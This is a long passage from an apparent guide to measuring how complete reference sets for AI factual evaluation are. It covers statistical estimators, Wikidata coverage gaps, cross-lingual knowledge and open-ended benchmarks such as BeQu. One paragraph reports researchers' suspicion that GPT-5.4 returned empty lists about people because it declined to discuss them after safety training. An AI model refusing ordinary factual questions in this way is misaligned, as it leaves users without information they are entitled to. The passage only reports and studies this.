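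The jackknife estimator leaves out one contributor at a time. If removing one pharmacist's reports removes many interactions from the collection, another pharmacist would probably have added many new ones. For k contributors, the average is D + f₁ × (k − 1) / k, or 450 + 95 = 545. The agency's 450 interactions therefore have a set recall of 90%, 83% or 74%, depending on the estimator. This wide spread is a reason for caution, because the estimators differ mainly in how they treat rare items, and the missing interactions are probably rare.

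Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019) applied these estimators to Wikidata in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*. They treated the site's edit history as a series of observations. Whenever an edit linked two items, such as a volcano and a country, they counted each item as seen, but at most once in any 30-day period. They then chose eight classes whose true size they could find elsewhere. For cathedrals in Mexico, for example, they used Wikipedia's list.

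The table compares the actual and estimated numbers of missing items in each class, both as percentages of the items recorded. The estimates are averages for the last four months of data.

| Class | Recorded | True size | Really missing | Good-Turing | Chao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech municipalities | 6,256 | 6,258 | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Paintings by Van Gogh | 848 | 864 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
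| Skyscrapers | 4,222 | 4,669 | 11% | 11% | 26% |
| Volcanoes | 1,273 | 1,500 | 18% | 7% | 23% |
| Hospitals | 10,215 | 12,090 | 18% | 8% | 11% |
| Video game consoles | 144 | 184 | 28% | 4% | 101% |
| Cathedrals in Mexico | 63 | 93 | 48% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Mountains | 444,222 | 1,000,809 | 125% | 33% | 44% |

Good-Turing estimates were nearly right for Czech municipalities and skyscrapers but too low for the other six classes, as expected when some items attract far more edits than others. The Chao estimator was sometimes closer and sometimes much worse; its estimate for video game consoles was about double the recorded number. Luggen and colleagues recommend the jackknife and a version of Good-Turing that limits the influence of items seen once, because these had the lowest errors over the whole history. They also consider the figure used for the true number of mountains rough.

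The methods assume that the class has a fixed membership, that observations are independent and random, that the same item can come up repeatedly, and that its chance of coming up does not change. Some violations are easy to spot. When someone added many Van Gogh paintings in one batch, most were new, and the estimates rose well above the true number before falling back. The pharmacists' survey would have the same problem if one pharmacist copied 50 entries from an obscure reference book. A common remedy is to limit how many items seen only once a single contributor can add to the count, for example to two standard deviations above the average for the others.

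The Mexican cathedral example is more worrying because nothing looked wrong. Both estimates of the total were within 2% of the 63 cathedrals recorded, but another 30 were missing. Editors had probably kept returning to the same well-documented buildings, so few cathedrals appeared only once. Similarly, if pharmacists all learned drug interactions from the same textbook, their reports would repeat its contents and the agency would conclude that its list was nearly complete.

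When the true total is unknown, Luggen and colleagues suggest checking whether the estimate has settled close to the recorded number. A gap of less than 0.1% indicates that a class is complete, and a gap above 10% indicates that it is incomplete. By this test, Wikidata seemed to have all the communes of France and municipalities of Japan, but not all waterfalls or red telephone boxes. The estimates therefore worked best for classes like municipalities, where they were least needed because a government can publish the full list.

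### A lower bound from first digits

Even without an edit history or a second source, the first digits of a suitable number attached to each item, such as a town's population, can show that a list is missing items. Benford's law predicts that the digit d comes first with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of the numbers should begin with 1 and about 5% with 9. The law suits quantities that grow by percentages. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population begins with 2, but a town of 9,000 has to grow by only 11% before its population begins with 1.

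Soulet, Giacometti and colleagues (2018), in *Representativeness of Knowledge Bases with the Generalized Benford’s Law*, turned this into a minimum number of missing facts. They count how many entries begin with each digit and compare the counts with the expected shares. Adding entries cannot reduce a digit's count, so a digit that is too common can reach its proper share only if the list gets longer. If f_d entries begin with digit d, B_d is that digit's expected share and N is now the number of entries on the list, then:

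missing facts ≥ (largest value of f_d / B_d) − N

In an invented list of 1,000 towns, 400 populations begin with 1. Since 400 is 30.1% of 1,329, the list must lack at least 329 towns. Many relations follow a variant of the law instead, with a parameter α that Soulet and colleagues can estimate from the list itself:

B_d = ((1 + d)^α − d^α) / (10^α − 1)

Values of α close to 0 give the ordinary law, and α = 1 makes all nine digits equally common. Estimating α from the list also requires assuming that the complete data would have the same α.

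The entries must also be correct and fairly numerous, and the largest must be at least ten times the smallest. People's heights in centimetres would not work, because nearly all begin with 1. A test of fit screens out unsuitable data, and it correctly rejected people's weights and the running times of films. Soulet and colleagues examined 2,920 relations in DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, and about half passed the test. They calculated that DBpedia lacked at least 46 million facts.

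To test how close the bound is to the true total, they deleted French towns from a list of at least about 35,000. When they deleted the smallest or largest towns first and used the known α, the bound was within 5% of the original total as long as more than 22,000 towns remained. When they deleted towns at random, the list still scored about 95% with only a few thousand left. Random deletion leaves the mix of digits unchanged, so the method detects missing towns only when their absence changes that mix.

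The agency would learn little from a method based on Benford's law. Manufacturers choose doses such as 5, 10 or 500 milligrams for convenience, so there is no reason to expect doses to follow the law. The number of patients taking each medicine might follow it, but that would give only a minimum for the number of missing medicines, and the agency can already get the exact number from the register.

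### Missing facts about a medicine on the list

A list can include every authorised medicine and still omit half of their interactions. Most methods for checking whether a medicine's entry is complete give a yes or no answer and don't estimate how many facts are missing.

The easiest method is to assume that if a knowledge base gives at least one value for a relation, such as one child of Marie Curie, it gives them all. This is called the partial completeness assumption. It should work for relations that allow only one value, such as a drug's maximum daily dose for adults, but an entry that lists one drug interaction may be missing 20 more.

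In *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016), Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues tested this assumption and several others on Wikidata and YAGO, another large knowledge base. For relations without an obvious answer, they picked 200 entries and asked three paid workers per entry to look for further values in the first four web pages from a search. They kept only the entries on which all three workers agreed, about 55%. "Complete" therefore means that no worker found more values in those four pages. The entries they dropped were probably the hardest to judge.

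When YAGO listed a person's place of birth, that entry was always complete. When it listed at least one child, the list of children was complete only 36% of the time, and on Wikidata only 15% of the time.

Two other signals identify few of the complete entries. The first is popularity, since people may be more likely to fill in entries for famous subjects. In YAGO, 78% of popular people had complete entries for children, but they made up only about 1% of the people whose entries were complete. The second signal is that an entry has not changed between an old version of the knowledge base and a new one. This might mean that the editors have run out of values to add, or that nobody has looked for any. Only 33% of the unchanged entries for place of birth were complete. Everyone was born somewhere, so an entry with no place of birth is unfinished even if it has not changed. For the agency, an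 interaction entry unchanged for five years could belong to a well-studied medicine or to a neglected one.

Galárraga and colleagues then used software to combine the signals. They labelled a sample of entries as complete or incomplete, added facts such as "is popular" and "has fewer than two parents listed", and ran a program that searches for rules linking those facts to the labels. One rule was that someone with a date of death but no place of death has an incomplete entry. Another was that someone who is not an adult has a complete entry for children, usually because they have none. They tested the rules on a fifth of the labelled entries, held out from training.

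They scored the rules using F1, which combines the percentage of entries labeled complete that really were complete with the percentage of complete entries that the rules found. F1 is high only if both percentages are high. The table gives the results for YAGO, next to those of a crude alternative that labels every entry complete.

| Relation | Complete when at least one value is listed | F1 if every entry counts as complete | F1 of learned rules |
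|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Citizenship | 97% | 4% | 100% |
| Place of death | 100% | 60% | 96% |
| Airport connections | 67% | 87% | 89% |
| University attended | 70% | 89% | 87% |
| Children | 36% | 71% | 78% |
| Spouses | 84% | 55% | 46% |

Razniewski and colleagues summarise this study as reaching 90–100% on everything except spouses, but the original figures are also lower for children, universities and airport connections. The rules did very well on relations that usually have one value, where finding a value almost guarantees that none are missing. All four exceptions are relations that can have any number of values. On these, the rules were hardly better than calling everything complete, and for universities and spouses they were worse. A drug can also have any number of interactions, so the agency should expect results more like those for airport connections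 than those for places of birth.

A different method identifies fields that should never be empty. In YAGO, only 2% of people had a recorded nationality and 2% had a recorded marriage, so the percentages alone could not show that everyone has a nationality but not everyone has a spouse. *Are All People Married?* (Lajus and Suchanek, 2018) compares the percentage in a whole class with the percentage in its subgroups. If 2% of women have a recorded spouse but the figure is much higher for royal consorts, marriage depends on the subgroup and cannot be obligatory. If the percentage hardly varies between subgroups, the attribute may be obligatory, in which case every entry without it has a gap.

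The comparison is valid only if the recorded facts are a random sample of the true ones. Editors may well document royalty more thoroughly than other people, in which case birthplaces would also be more common in royal entries, and the method would wrongly rule out birthplace as obligatory. According to Razniewski and colleagues, the method reached 80% precision at 40% recall, meaning that 80% of the attributes it identified were obligatory and it found 40% of all obligatory attributes. The agency does not need to infer which attributes are obligatory. It can decide that every medicine must have an active ingredient and a maximum dose, then look for blanks. That check is reliable and takes little effort, but it will not find a missing interaction in a field that already lists others.

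### Counts that somebody has published

Sometimes a text gives the number of items without naming them, as when a biography mentions that someone had four children. Unlike the signals above, such a count directly shows how many items the reference set is missing.

Mirza, Razniewski and Nutt, in *Expanding Wikidata’s Parenthood Information by 178%, or How To Mine Relation Cardinalities*, used simple text patterns to find how many children people have from Wikipedia articles. *Cardinal Virtues* (2017) reports that 30 handwritten patterns were enough to find this number for 86,227 people, and that 94.3% of the numbers were correct. Razniewski and colleagues note that Wikidata listed all the children of only 2.65% of these people, or about 2,300.

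Writing patterns by hand for every relation would take too long, so Mirza, Razniewski and colleagues (2018), in *Enriching Knowledge Bases with Counting Quantifiers*, trained software to find the counts. As training examples, they used the number of values already in the knowledge base, though these numbers are often too low because the knowledge base is incomplete. The software also had to recognize that a "trilogy" means three books, and to add counts together, so that someone who wrote three books and 20 articles has 23 publications. Precision averaged 60% over five relations. A current language model would probably do better, but it would still need a text that states the number.

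Wording can also hint that a list is complete. "Marie has two daughters, Irène and Ève" suggests that there are no others, while "Marie brought her child Irène to school" is weaker evidence. Razniewski and colleagues report that classifiers trained on such differences reached an F1 of 45–75% over five relations and did better with paragraphs than with single sentences.

Checking a list against a published count mainly assumes that the count's author and the list's compiler were counting the same things. If the list has more entries than the published number, either an entry is wrong or the definitions differ. A difference in definitions is harder to notice when the list is shorter, because it looks as if entries are simply missing. Counts are still the best evidence where they exist. If the regulator's annual report gives the number of authorised medicines, the agency can check its list in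 a minute, but it can't check serious interactions this way because no annual report gives their number.

### Recall relative to a source or a use

When evaluators can't determine the true total, they can measure relative recall, the share of a chosen collection of facts, such as one drawn from another source, that the set contains. In one project that Razniewski and colleagues describe, researchers extracted statements from 1.2 million sentences in elementary science textbooks, Wikipedia and dictionaries, then looked for them in five knowledge bases. The best contained 23.2% of the statements and the worst 0.1%. Such figures depend partly on how researchers match statements, since "works at" and "employer" may express the same relation.

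A comparison limited to high-severity interactions can be more useful for safety. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* also used a reference set of such interactions, and found 91% of them in Multum, a commercial database. That figure doesn't show how many interactions Multum lacks in total, but a hospital may care more about the missing 9% of severe ones than about thousands of mild ones. The comparison fails if the source and the reference set omit the same interactions, and the percentage won't show whether they do.

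An evaluator can also compare one entry with others like it. If most blood thinners on the agency's list have a field for kidney disease and one does not, that entry probably has a gap. But if every entry lacks the field, this comparison won't reveal the gap.

A reference set can also be compared with how it will be used, instead of with another source. *Demand-Weighted Completeness Prediction for a Knowledge Base* (2018), a study from Amazon's Alexa team, weights facts by how often people ask for them. The team used records of past questions to work out which kinds of fact people request about each kind of subject, and to predict what they would request about new subjects. The team could then set a target, such as answering 95% of questions, and see what was missing. For the subjects they examined, which were not a representative sample, the knowledge base held 58% of the kinds of fact the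 target required.

Weighting facts by demand makes sense for a voice assistant but is risky for the agency. In the invented helpline data, callers ask 24,230 questions a year about the six medicine facts. A list with only the four everyday facts, about the hay-fever tablet, the painkiller, the cough syrup and the antibiotic, would contain 67% of the facts and cover 24,000 of the questions, or 99%. But wrong answers about all six facts would cause 57.2 serious injuries a year, and 26 of those would come from the two missing facts, about the arthritis medicine and the blood thinner. The list's recall is therefore only 55% when facts are weighted by harm.

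### The unknown weight of what is missing

The agency could calculate that 55% only because it already knew both missing facts and had estimated their harm. None of the statistical methods can produce such a figure for unidentified facts, because they estimate how many facts of a defined kind are missing and count a fatal interaction the same as a mild one.

The missing facts could matter more or less than average. Compilers tend to record the most dangerous interactions first, which would leave mostly minor ones off the list. But two sets of compilers may have missed an interaction because it is rare or new, in which case doctors are less likely to catch a wrong answer about it.

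There is also little evidence on how accurate the estimated counts are. Testing an estimator requires a class whose true size is known, and there are few of these. They tend to be classes with an official register or an enthusiast's list, and estimators may do worse on messier subjects. Razniewski and colleagues recommend looking for published counts first, also comparing entries with one another, and using statistical estimates only as a last resort.

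The agency should keep searching, because the two-list calculation suggests that 40 interactions are still missing. It should also warn that the 92% figure could be far too high if the compilers of both lists tended to overlook the same interactions. Records of actual harm would be a better guide to where to search. If investigators traced 100 recent hospital admissions to drug interactions and the merged list contained the cause of 97, the list would cover about 97% of the recorded harm, regardless of how many interactions exist. The records would also identify the interactions behind the other three admissions, so the agency could add them the same day. However, such records omit every case in which the doctor never suspected an interaction, and those cases are likely to involve the same obscure combinations that the compilers missed.

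## Checking the set for uneven coverage

Interactions that doctors never suspect probably involve rare medicines more often than common ones, so the agency's list is likely to be less complete for rare medicines. Suppose the agency in the invented example estimates that there are 1,700 must-know facts about common medicines, of which its list contains 1,600, and 800 about rare medicines, of which it contains 400. Set recall is then 94% for common medicines and 50% for rare ones. The overall figure of 80% doesn't show how much weaker the list is for patients with rare diseases.

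Compilers can look for such gaps by comparing a list's make-up with that of its scope. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for Wikipedia and Wikidata. Their results also matter for factuality tests, many of which use facts from these two sites. FACTS Parametric, for example, accepts only answers that Wikipedia supports.

### Measured gaps in Wikipedia and Wikidata

*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) analysed an August 2026 snapshot with entries for about 6.5 million people. The table shows four results alongside the study's comparison figures. The last column gives the percentage of people whose entries had usable information for each result.

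| Group | Share in Wikidata | Comparison figure | People with usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28.7% | 50% (parity) | 80.3% |
| Citizens of Western Europe and North America | about 53% of citizenship statements | 14% of world population | 38.3% |
| People born in rural areas | 2.5% | 27.4% (global baseline) | 28.3% |
| People who are not heterosexual | 75.5% | 12% (surveys) | 0.2% |

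Women make up a smaller share of the people covered in English Wikipedia than in Wikidata. WikiProject Women in Red, a volunteer group that writes articles about women, counted 432,400 women among Wikipedia's 2,125,458 biographies in April 2026, or 20.34%. The share had passed 20% only in December 2024. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025) used a different method and found about 17%, so figures from different sources can't be combined into a reliable trend. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, cites evidence that Wikidata reflects real-world gender diversity while Wikipedia exaggerates the imbalance.

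The importance of the people described doesn't easily explain some of the language gaps. Czech speakers are about 0.15% of the world's population, but Czech accounts for over 7% of Wikidata's statements about the languages people speak or write, while Hindi accounts for 0.17%. The most likely explanation is that someone entered a lot of Czech data. Kronk also checked which languages people's names appear in. Every person had a name in English, 68% had one in German, 18% in Hindi and 5% in Swahili. Counting Wikipedia articles by language would be a poor substitute for such checks. Pew Research Center's *English is the most common language on Wikipedia* reports that the English edition had 6.9 million articles in January 2025, but that automated programs have boosted the Swedish and Cebuano editions.

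Popular subjects also have much fuller entries than obscure ones. Giordano and Razniewski drew 10,000 subjects at random from Wikipedia and excluded any with fewer than ten statements on Wikidata. Even so, 62% of those left had fewer than 20 statements, and only 5% had 50 or more.

How misleading such figures are depends on why information is missing. If it is missing completely at random, the entries that have it are a fair sample of the rest. If the chance of a gap depends only on things the database records, such as how famous someone is, an analyst can correct for it. The analyst can't do this if the chance depends on the missing value itself. Kronk's tests ruled out that information was missing completely at random for any property, and suggested that for sexual orientation and ethnicity the gaps depend on the missing values.

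Sexual orientation shows the effect. Editors rarely record that someone is heterosexual, so three quarters of the recorded orientations are something else. Counting everyone without a statement as heterosexual lowers that share to less than 0.2%. Survey estimates are about 12%, so neither figure is a usable estimate. The agency could make the same mistake with kidney disease. If its compilers fill in the kidney field only when the dose has to change, every medicine with an entry will need a lower dose, and a blank could mean either "no change needed" or "nobody checked".

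The rural figure is also uncertain. Kronk classified the birthplaces of 1,843,024 people as urban or rural, but could not classify those of another 508,270, often because Wikidata had no coordinates for the place. If all of these were rural, the rural share would rise from 2.5% to 23.6%, close to the comparison figure. That is the extreme case, but villages probably lack coordinates more often than cities do. Kronk also used a single map for all birth dates, so some places that were villages when the person was born are counted as urban.

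### A gap in the source or in the world's records

Comparing a field's share of articles about women with 50% can't show whether editors overlooked women or the field had few women to write about. Distinguishing the two requires counting the people who could have had an article.

David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar made such a count for biology, listing all 2,104 women and 3,721 men with tenured or tenure-track posts in the biology departments of leading US research universities in 2024 and checking who had a Wikipedia biography. According to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026), 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had one. That comes to about 197 women and 278 men. Women had 41% of the biographies but held only 36% of the posts, so Wikipedia covered them more fully than men. Their share of the biographies falls short of a 50% target because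 of the make-up of the departments, and adding women's biographies until the numbers were equal would make the coverage less representative of those departments.

Across all ranks, women were 25% more likely than men to have a biography, but among full professors they were about 53% more likely (19.4% of women and 12.7% of men had one). The overall gap is smaller because women made up 47% of assistant professors, who rarely have biographies, but only 30% of full professors.

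The difference is also recent. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that women in this group were significantly less likely than men to have a biography until 2018, and that the trend reversed in 2022. Editors affiliated with Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015. The review also describes a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, in which women in science and engineering were more likely than their male colleagues to have an article, with no difference in other fields.

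Comparing people with similar records is another way to separate the two kinds of gap. *The representation of female economists on Wikipedia* (Venus, 2024) found that female economists were 53% less likely than male economists to have an entry. After allowing for characteristics that indicate whether someone meets Wikipedia's notability criteria, the difference was 9%. Most of the gap therefore came from differences in economists' records, and a smaller part from editors' choices between people with similar records. This assumes that the records themselves are fair. If journals or prize committees had passed over women, allowing for publications and prizes would hide that unfairness.

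Other evidence points the opposite way from the biology result. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, reports that women and people of colour are systematically less likely to have articles than similarly notable white men. The studies may all be right, since they cover different fields and years. The biology researchers also warn against applying their result to other sciences. A compiler should not apply a standard correction for gender, because it would make the imbalance worse in some fields.

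The distinction affects what the agency can do about a gap. Suppose its list has no children's dose for a certain medicine. If a children's hospital has an established dose in its own handbook, the gap is in the agency's source, and a pharmacist can fill it. But if no trial of the medicine ever enrolled children, there may be no established dose. The gold answer should then be that no dose has been established. That answer belongs on the list because an assistant that scales down the adult dose could harm a child.

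### Facts that a model can state in only one language

A balanced list can still miss a gap in the model if evaluators use it in only one language. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) extended the LAMA probe's fill-in-the-gap method to 23 languages. Of the facts that the multilingual version of BERT got right in at least one language, it got half right in only one, and just 3% in more than five. In Chinese, for example, it correctly named Tencent as the developer of the messaging service Tencent QQ, but in English it answered "QQ". English and Dutch, the most similar pair, had 34% of their correct answers in common. The models tested were weak, with less than 15% accuracy even in languages with plenty of text, so a small overlap is not surprising. *X-FACTR* also could not test every fact in every language, because Wikidata lacked some translations.

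Newer models do better but still lose many facts between languages. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt. A model drafted 384 questions from these articles, and human annotators checked both the questions and their translations into the other 11 languages. Eight models then answered closed-book. One of the two measures was the transfer score:

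transfer = facts stated correctly in both languages / facts stated correctly in the original language

Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model overall, had a transfer score of 65%, so about a third of what it knew in one language did not carry over to another. Scores ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100% for German facts in Indonesian, and were generally higher between languages with the same script. No language supplied more than 64 questions, so the highest and lowest scores are rough estimates. The test assumes that models saw little about a subject in languages whose Wikipedia had no article on it.

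Often the model has the knowledge but does not retrieve it. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62% to 70%. With the title of the original article, the score reached 76%. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) likewise found that moving between languages while answering improves recall. *PolyFact* (2026) cites research that traces such failures to two steps: connecting the question to a representation that languages share, and expressing the answer in the right language.

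Most of the models in the 2025 test are now out of date, but newer models still have the problem. According to *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), the inconsistency has shifted to harder questions as models have improved, and is more common for rarer information. A medicines assistant would therefore probably be weakest on rare medicines in the language with the least text. An evaluator who tested rare medicines only in languages with more text would miss this.

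Giving the assistant documents to read helps with missing knowledge but creates a risk that its answers will depend on the language of the question. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in one of five other languages. In the first test, only the non-English article contained the answer. The larger commercial models did about equally well whichever language the question was in, but three small open-weight models did 12 to 18 percentage points better when the question was in the same language as the article with the answer. In the second test, they changed the fact in the English article so that the two articles disagreed, and models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. If the agency updated a maximum dose in only one of two leaflets, patients could be told different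 doses depending on the language they used.

Suppose the country in the invented example has two official languages and the assistant gets 95% of the facts right in each. If it misses the same 100 facts in both languages, the facts it gets right in both make up 95% of the list. If it misses a different 100 in each, they make up only 90%. The average for each language is the same in either case, so the agency has to compare the results fact by fact to tell which is true.

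### Reporting by group and reweighting

Averages hide gaps between subjects in the same way. Suppose the assistant is tested on the agency's 1,600 facts about common medicines and 400 about rare ones, and gets 98% and 70% of them right:

(1,600 × 0.98 + 400 × 0.70) / 2,000 = (1,568 + 280) / 2,000 = 92.4%

The overall score of 92.4% does not show that the assistant fails on almost one in three facts about rare medicines. The score misses the illustrative requirement of 95%, but the agency could make the same assistant pass by changing the mix of facts. With 1,800 facts about common medicines and 200 about rare ones, the same success rates of 98% and 70% would give 1,764 + 140 = 1,904 correct answers, or 95.2%.

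The simplest remedy is to report each group's score next to the total. The evaluator has to label every fact by group first, and should choose the groups before seeing any results. With 20 groups, one or two may look weak by chance, and an evaluator who picks the groups afterwards can divide almost any test so that the results look good or bad. The groups should cover areas where an error could go unnoticed or do unusual harm, such as rare medicines, doses for children, pregnancy, kidney disease and the smaller language.

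Combinations of groups need checking too. Kronk found that women had 0.57 times their expected share of Wikidata's entries, but women from outside Western Europe and North America had only 0.11 times theirs. Reports on gender alone or region alone would understate that gap. But each added division makes the groups smaller. If the 400 facts about rare medicines are a random sample, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If only 20 of them concern children, the same score on those 20 has a margin of about 20 points, which is too wide to be much use. Requirement use has no sampling margin, but the agency would still want more than 20 facts before saying the assistant is safe for children with rare diseases.

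Reweighting combines the group scores in proportions that fit the purpose, instead of in proportion to the number of facts on the list. With w for a group's weight and a for the accuracy on that group:

weighted score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, where the weights add up to 1

The assistant's two success rates, 98% and 70%, give very different totals under different weights. The weights are invented.

| What the weights reflect | Common medicines | Rare medicines | Weighted score |
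|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the helpline | 95% | 5% | 96.6% |
| Facts on the list | 80% | 20% | 92.4% |
| Serious injuries from wrong answers | 50% | 50% | 84.0% |
| Number of authorised medicines | 40% | 60% | 81.2% |

Reweighting requires a trustworthy source for the weights, such as the register or the helpline's records. The facts tested in each group must also be typical of that group. If the 400 facts about rare medicines all concern the best-documented ones, increasing their weight gives an unrepresentative sample more influence over the total. A group with no facts has no score to weight. Reweighting also makes results less stable when a small group gets a large weight, because a few answers can move the total by several points.

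When these conditions hold, reweighting works well for sampling use but poorly for requirement use, because even a well-chosen weighted total lets strong results on one group make up for weak results on another. An assistant's knowledge of hay-fever tablets doesn't help a patient with a rare disease. The agency should set a minimum score for each group that matters and use the weighted total only to describe average performance.

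### Letting the model choose the facts

Reporting scores by group reveals weaknesses only in groups that somebody thought to label. A model can score well on a fixed set and still do badly on a whole subject that nobody writing the set thought of. Researchers call this wider problem availability bias. The name refers to a habit that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

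One way round this is to let the model decide what to state, then check it. GPTKB is a knowledge base made entirely from a model's answers. Its makers asked the model for triples about one subject, picked out the names among the objects, asked for triples about each of those, and repeated the process. According to Giordano and Razniewski, version 1.5 has 100 million triples about 6 million subjects and cost over $10,000 to produce, but its makers had tested only small samples of triples for accuracy.

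Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, applied the same idea to whole encyclopedia articles, in five steps:

1. The model writes an article from memory about a starting subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. It drafts the section headings first, then the text, and marks the names of other subjects as links.
2. Software merges different spellings of a name. The model then rejects links that are too general for an article, such as "engineer", and a comparison of meanings merges duplicates such as "Deutschland" and "Germany".
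3. The remaining links join a queue, and the model writes an article about each, which produces more links.
4. For a sample of articles, a second model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracts up to ten separate claims from each. Software searches for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article cannot influence what it finds.
5. The second model labels each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from the evidence.

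GPT-5 mini wrote 1,008,947 articles in this way. In a random sample of 1,000, Wikipedia had an article on 567 of the subjects. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of GPT-5 mini's claims about those 567 subjects and refuted 1.2%, and the remaining 30.5% were undecidable. If the labels are right, the share of correct claims could be from 68.4% to almost 99%.

Support again varied widely around the average. Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims in articles one link away from Vannevar Bush, but only 56% in those six links away. Over that distance, the undecidable share rose from 4% to 43%, while the refuted share was still only 1% at six links. (The first group had only ten articles, but the decline continued through the larger ones.) Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about distant subjects, and that the evidence simply doesn't cover the model's knowledge of them.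 Their data do not establish this, because Wikipedia's articles on obscure subjects are probably shorter and would leave more claims undecided, whether true or invented. In *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper on the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) accept that the evidence cannot separate obscure knowledge from plausible invention.

More evidence sometimes settles claims that Wikipedia leaves undecided. For GPT-5 mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four claims and left six undecided, but a search of selected websites supported five of those six. Across the random sample, though, the websites supported only 56.5% of claims about the subjects they covered, a smaller share than Wikipedia supported for the subjects it covered.

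Saeed and Razniewski also compare the 68.4% with scores above 90% on the exam benchmark MMLU, and attribute the difference to availability bias. But much of the difference could come from the marking rather than the choice of subjects. Each MMLU question offers four possible answers, and the graders already know which one is correct, so no answer can be undecidable.

Letting the model choose also replaces the authors' bias with the model's own. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 all started from Vannevar Bush, but after about 120,000 articles each, only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections. Wikipedia covered 94% of these shared subjects, but only 71% to 72% of a sample of the others. A model that keeps to well-documented subjects may therefore look more accurate than one that also covers obscure ones. The method has a more basic flaw for the agency, because an assistant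 that chooses its own questions can leave out the dangerous interactions it doesn't know.

### What open-ended tests can establish

*Beyond Questions*, by Giordano and Razniewski, introduces BeQu, a benchmark that specifies the subjects but not which facts a model should state about them. It has 10,000 subjects, and the main comparison of 20 models uses a random 500. For each subject, software collects the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, and a model extracts about 110 reference facts from the article and from short excerpts of the documents. The tested model lists as many facts about the subject as it can, in the form of triples. A judging model, Gemma 4 26B, checks each triple against the most relevant passages to measure precision, and checks each reference fact against the triples to measure model coverage.

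BeQu's top scores, 92.8% for precision and just under 35% for coverage, are both measured against the 20 documents, which contain only 41% of what 200 contain. Suppose the larger collection has 100 facts about a subject and the smaller one has 41 of them. A model that states 35% of the 41 has stated about 14. It may also have stated anywhere from none to all of the other 59, so its coverage of the larger collection could be anywhere from 14% to 73%. True statements that appear only in the larger collection also count against its precision. The rankings are more reliable than the scores, since every model was measured against the same documents.

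BeQu also includes a control that needs no reference documents. Giordano and Razniewski asked three of the models about 100 made-up subjects, such as the "Gulf of Varennes" and the "Helios Prize for Digital Arts", for which the only correct response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 made claims about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. The agency could easily run a similar test because it has a complete register of authorised medicines. It could invent names that sound like medicines, confirm that they aren't on the register, and count how often the assistant offers a dose.

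Coverage may be low partly because models leave out facts they know. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it was declining to discuss people, perhaps because of its safety training. Claude Opus 4.6 returned 90 empty lists out of 500 on its low reasoning setting and 15 on its high one, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of its empty lists.

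The instructions also limited how much the models wrote by suggesting 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects but only 5 or 10 for less popular ones, although the reference had about 110 facts per subject. When the researchers raised the suggested numbers from the lowest range they tried, GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 20.7% to 27.4% and then levelled off. Coverage therefore measures the facts a model includes without being asked for each one. That still matters to a patient who asks about a medicine's dangers without knowing which ones to ask about.

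A second objection is that the judge's labels may be wrong. Giordano and Razniewski compared them with human labels on 200 items and found 84% agreement for precision, 75% for coverage and 80% overall. Disagreements in both directions would partly cancel out, but some seem to come from the judge being too strict. For example, a model described the Portuguese railway Ramal de Braga as a railway line and gave its connections and length, but the judge did not credit it with the reference fact that this is a branch line. Such strictness lowers every model's coverage, perhaps more for models that phrase facts in unusual ways.

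Two further checks suggest that the judge rarely accepts a false statement but often fails to confirm a true one. Giordano and Razniewski took facts from Wikipedia, replaced the object of each with one from another subject, and gave the altered facts to the judge as if a model had written them. The judge accepted 2.2% of them. It accepted 91.5% of the unaltered Wikipedia facts but 56.2% of the facts extracted from the web documents, even though those documents were part of the evidence. Some of these extracted facts were faulty, and in other cases the search did not find the right passage. A reported precision of 64% therefore doesn't mean that 36% of a model's statements are false.

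Open-ended tests also have some of the uneven coverage they are meant to avoid. BeQu takes all its subjects from Wikipedia and excludes thin entries, which removes many of the obscure ones. Even among the remaining subjects, GPT-5.4 covered 24% of the reference facts for the least popular and 39% for the most popular, with little change in precision.

The agency can't certify an assistant with a test like this, but it can use assistants to improve its list. It could ask several models for every serious interaction they know for each rare medicine, and have a pharmacist check any that are not on the list. Some will be made up, and models trained on similar text may make up the same one, so agreement between them is not proof. But a pharmacist can look up a named interaction in a few minutes, and the models may name some that nobody would otherwise have thought to check.

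## Keeping the answers correct and current

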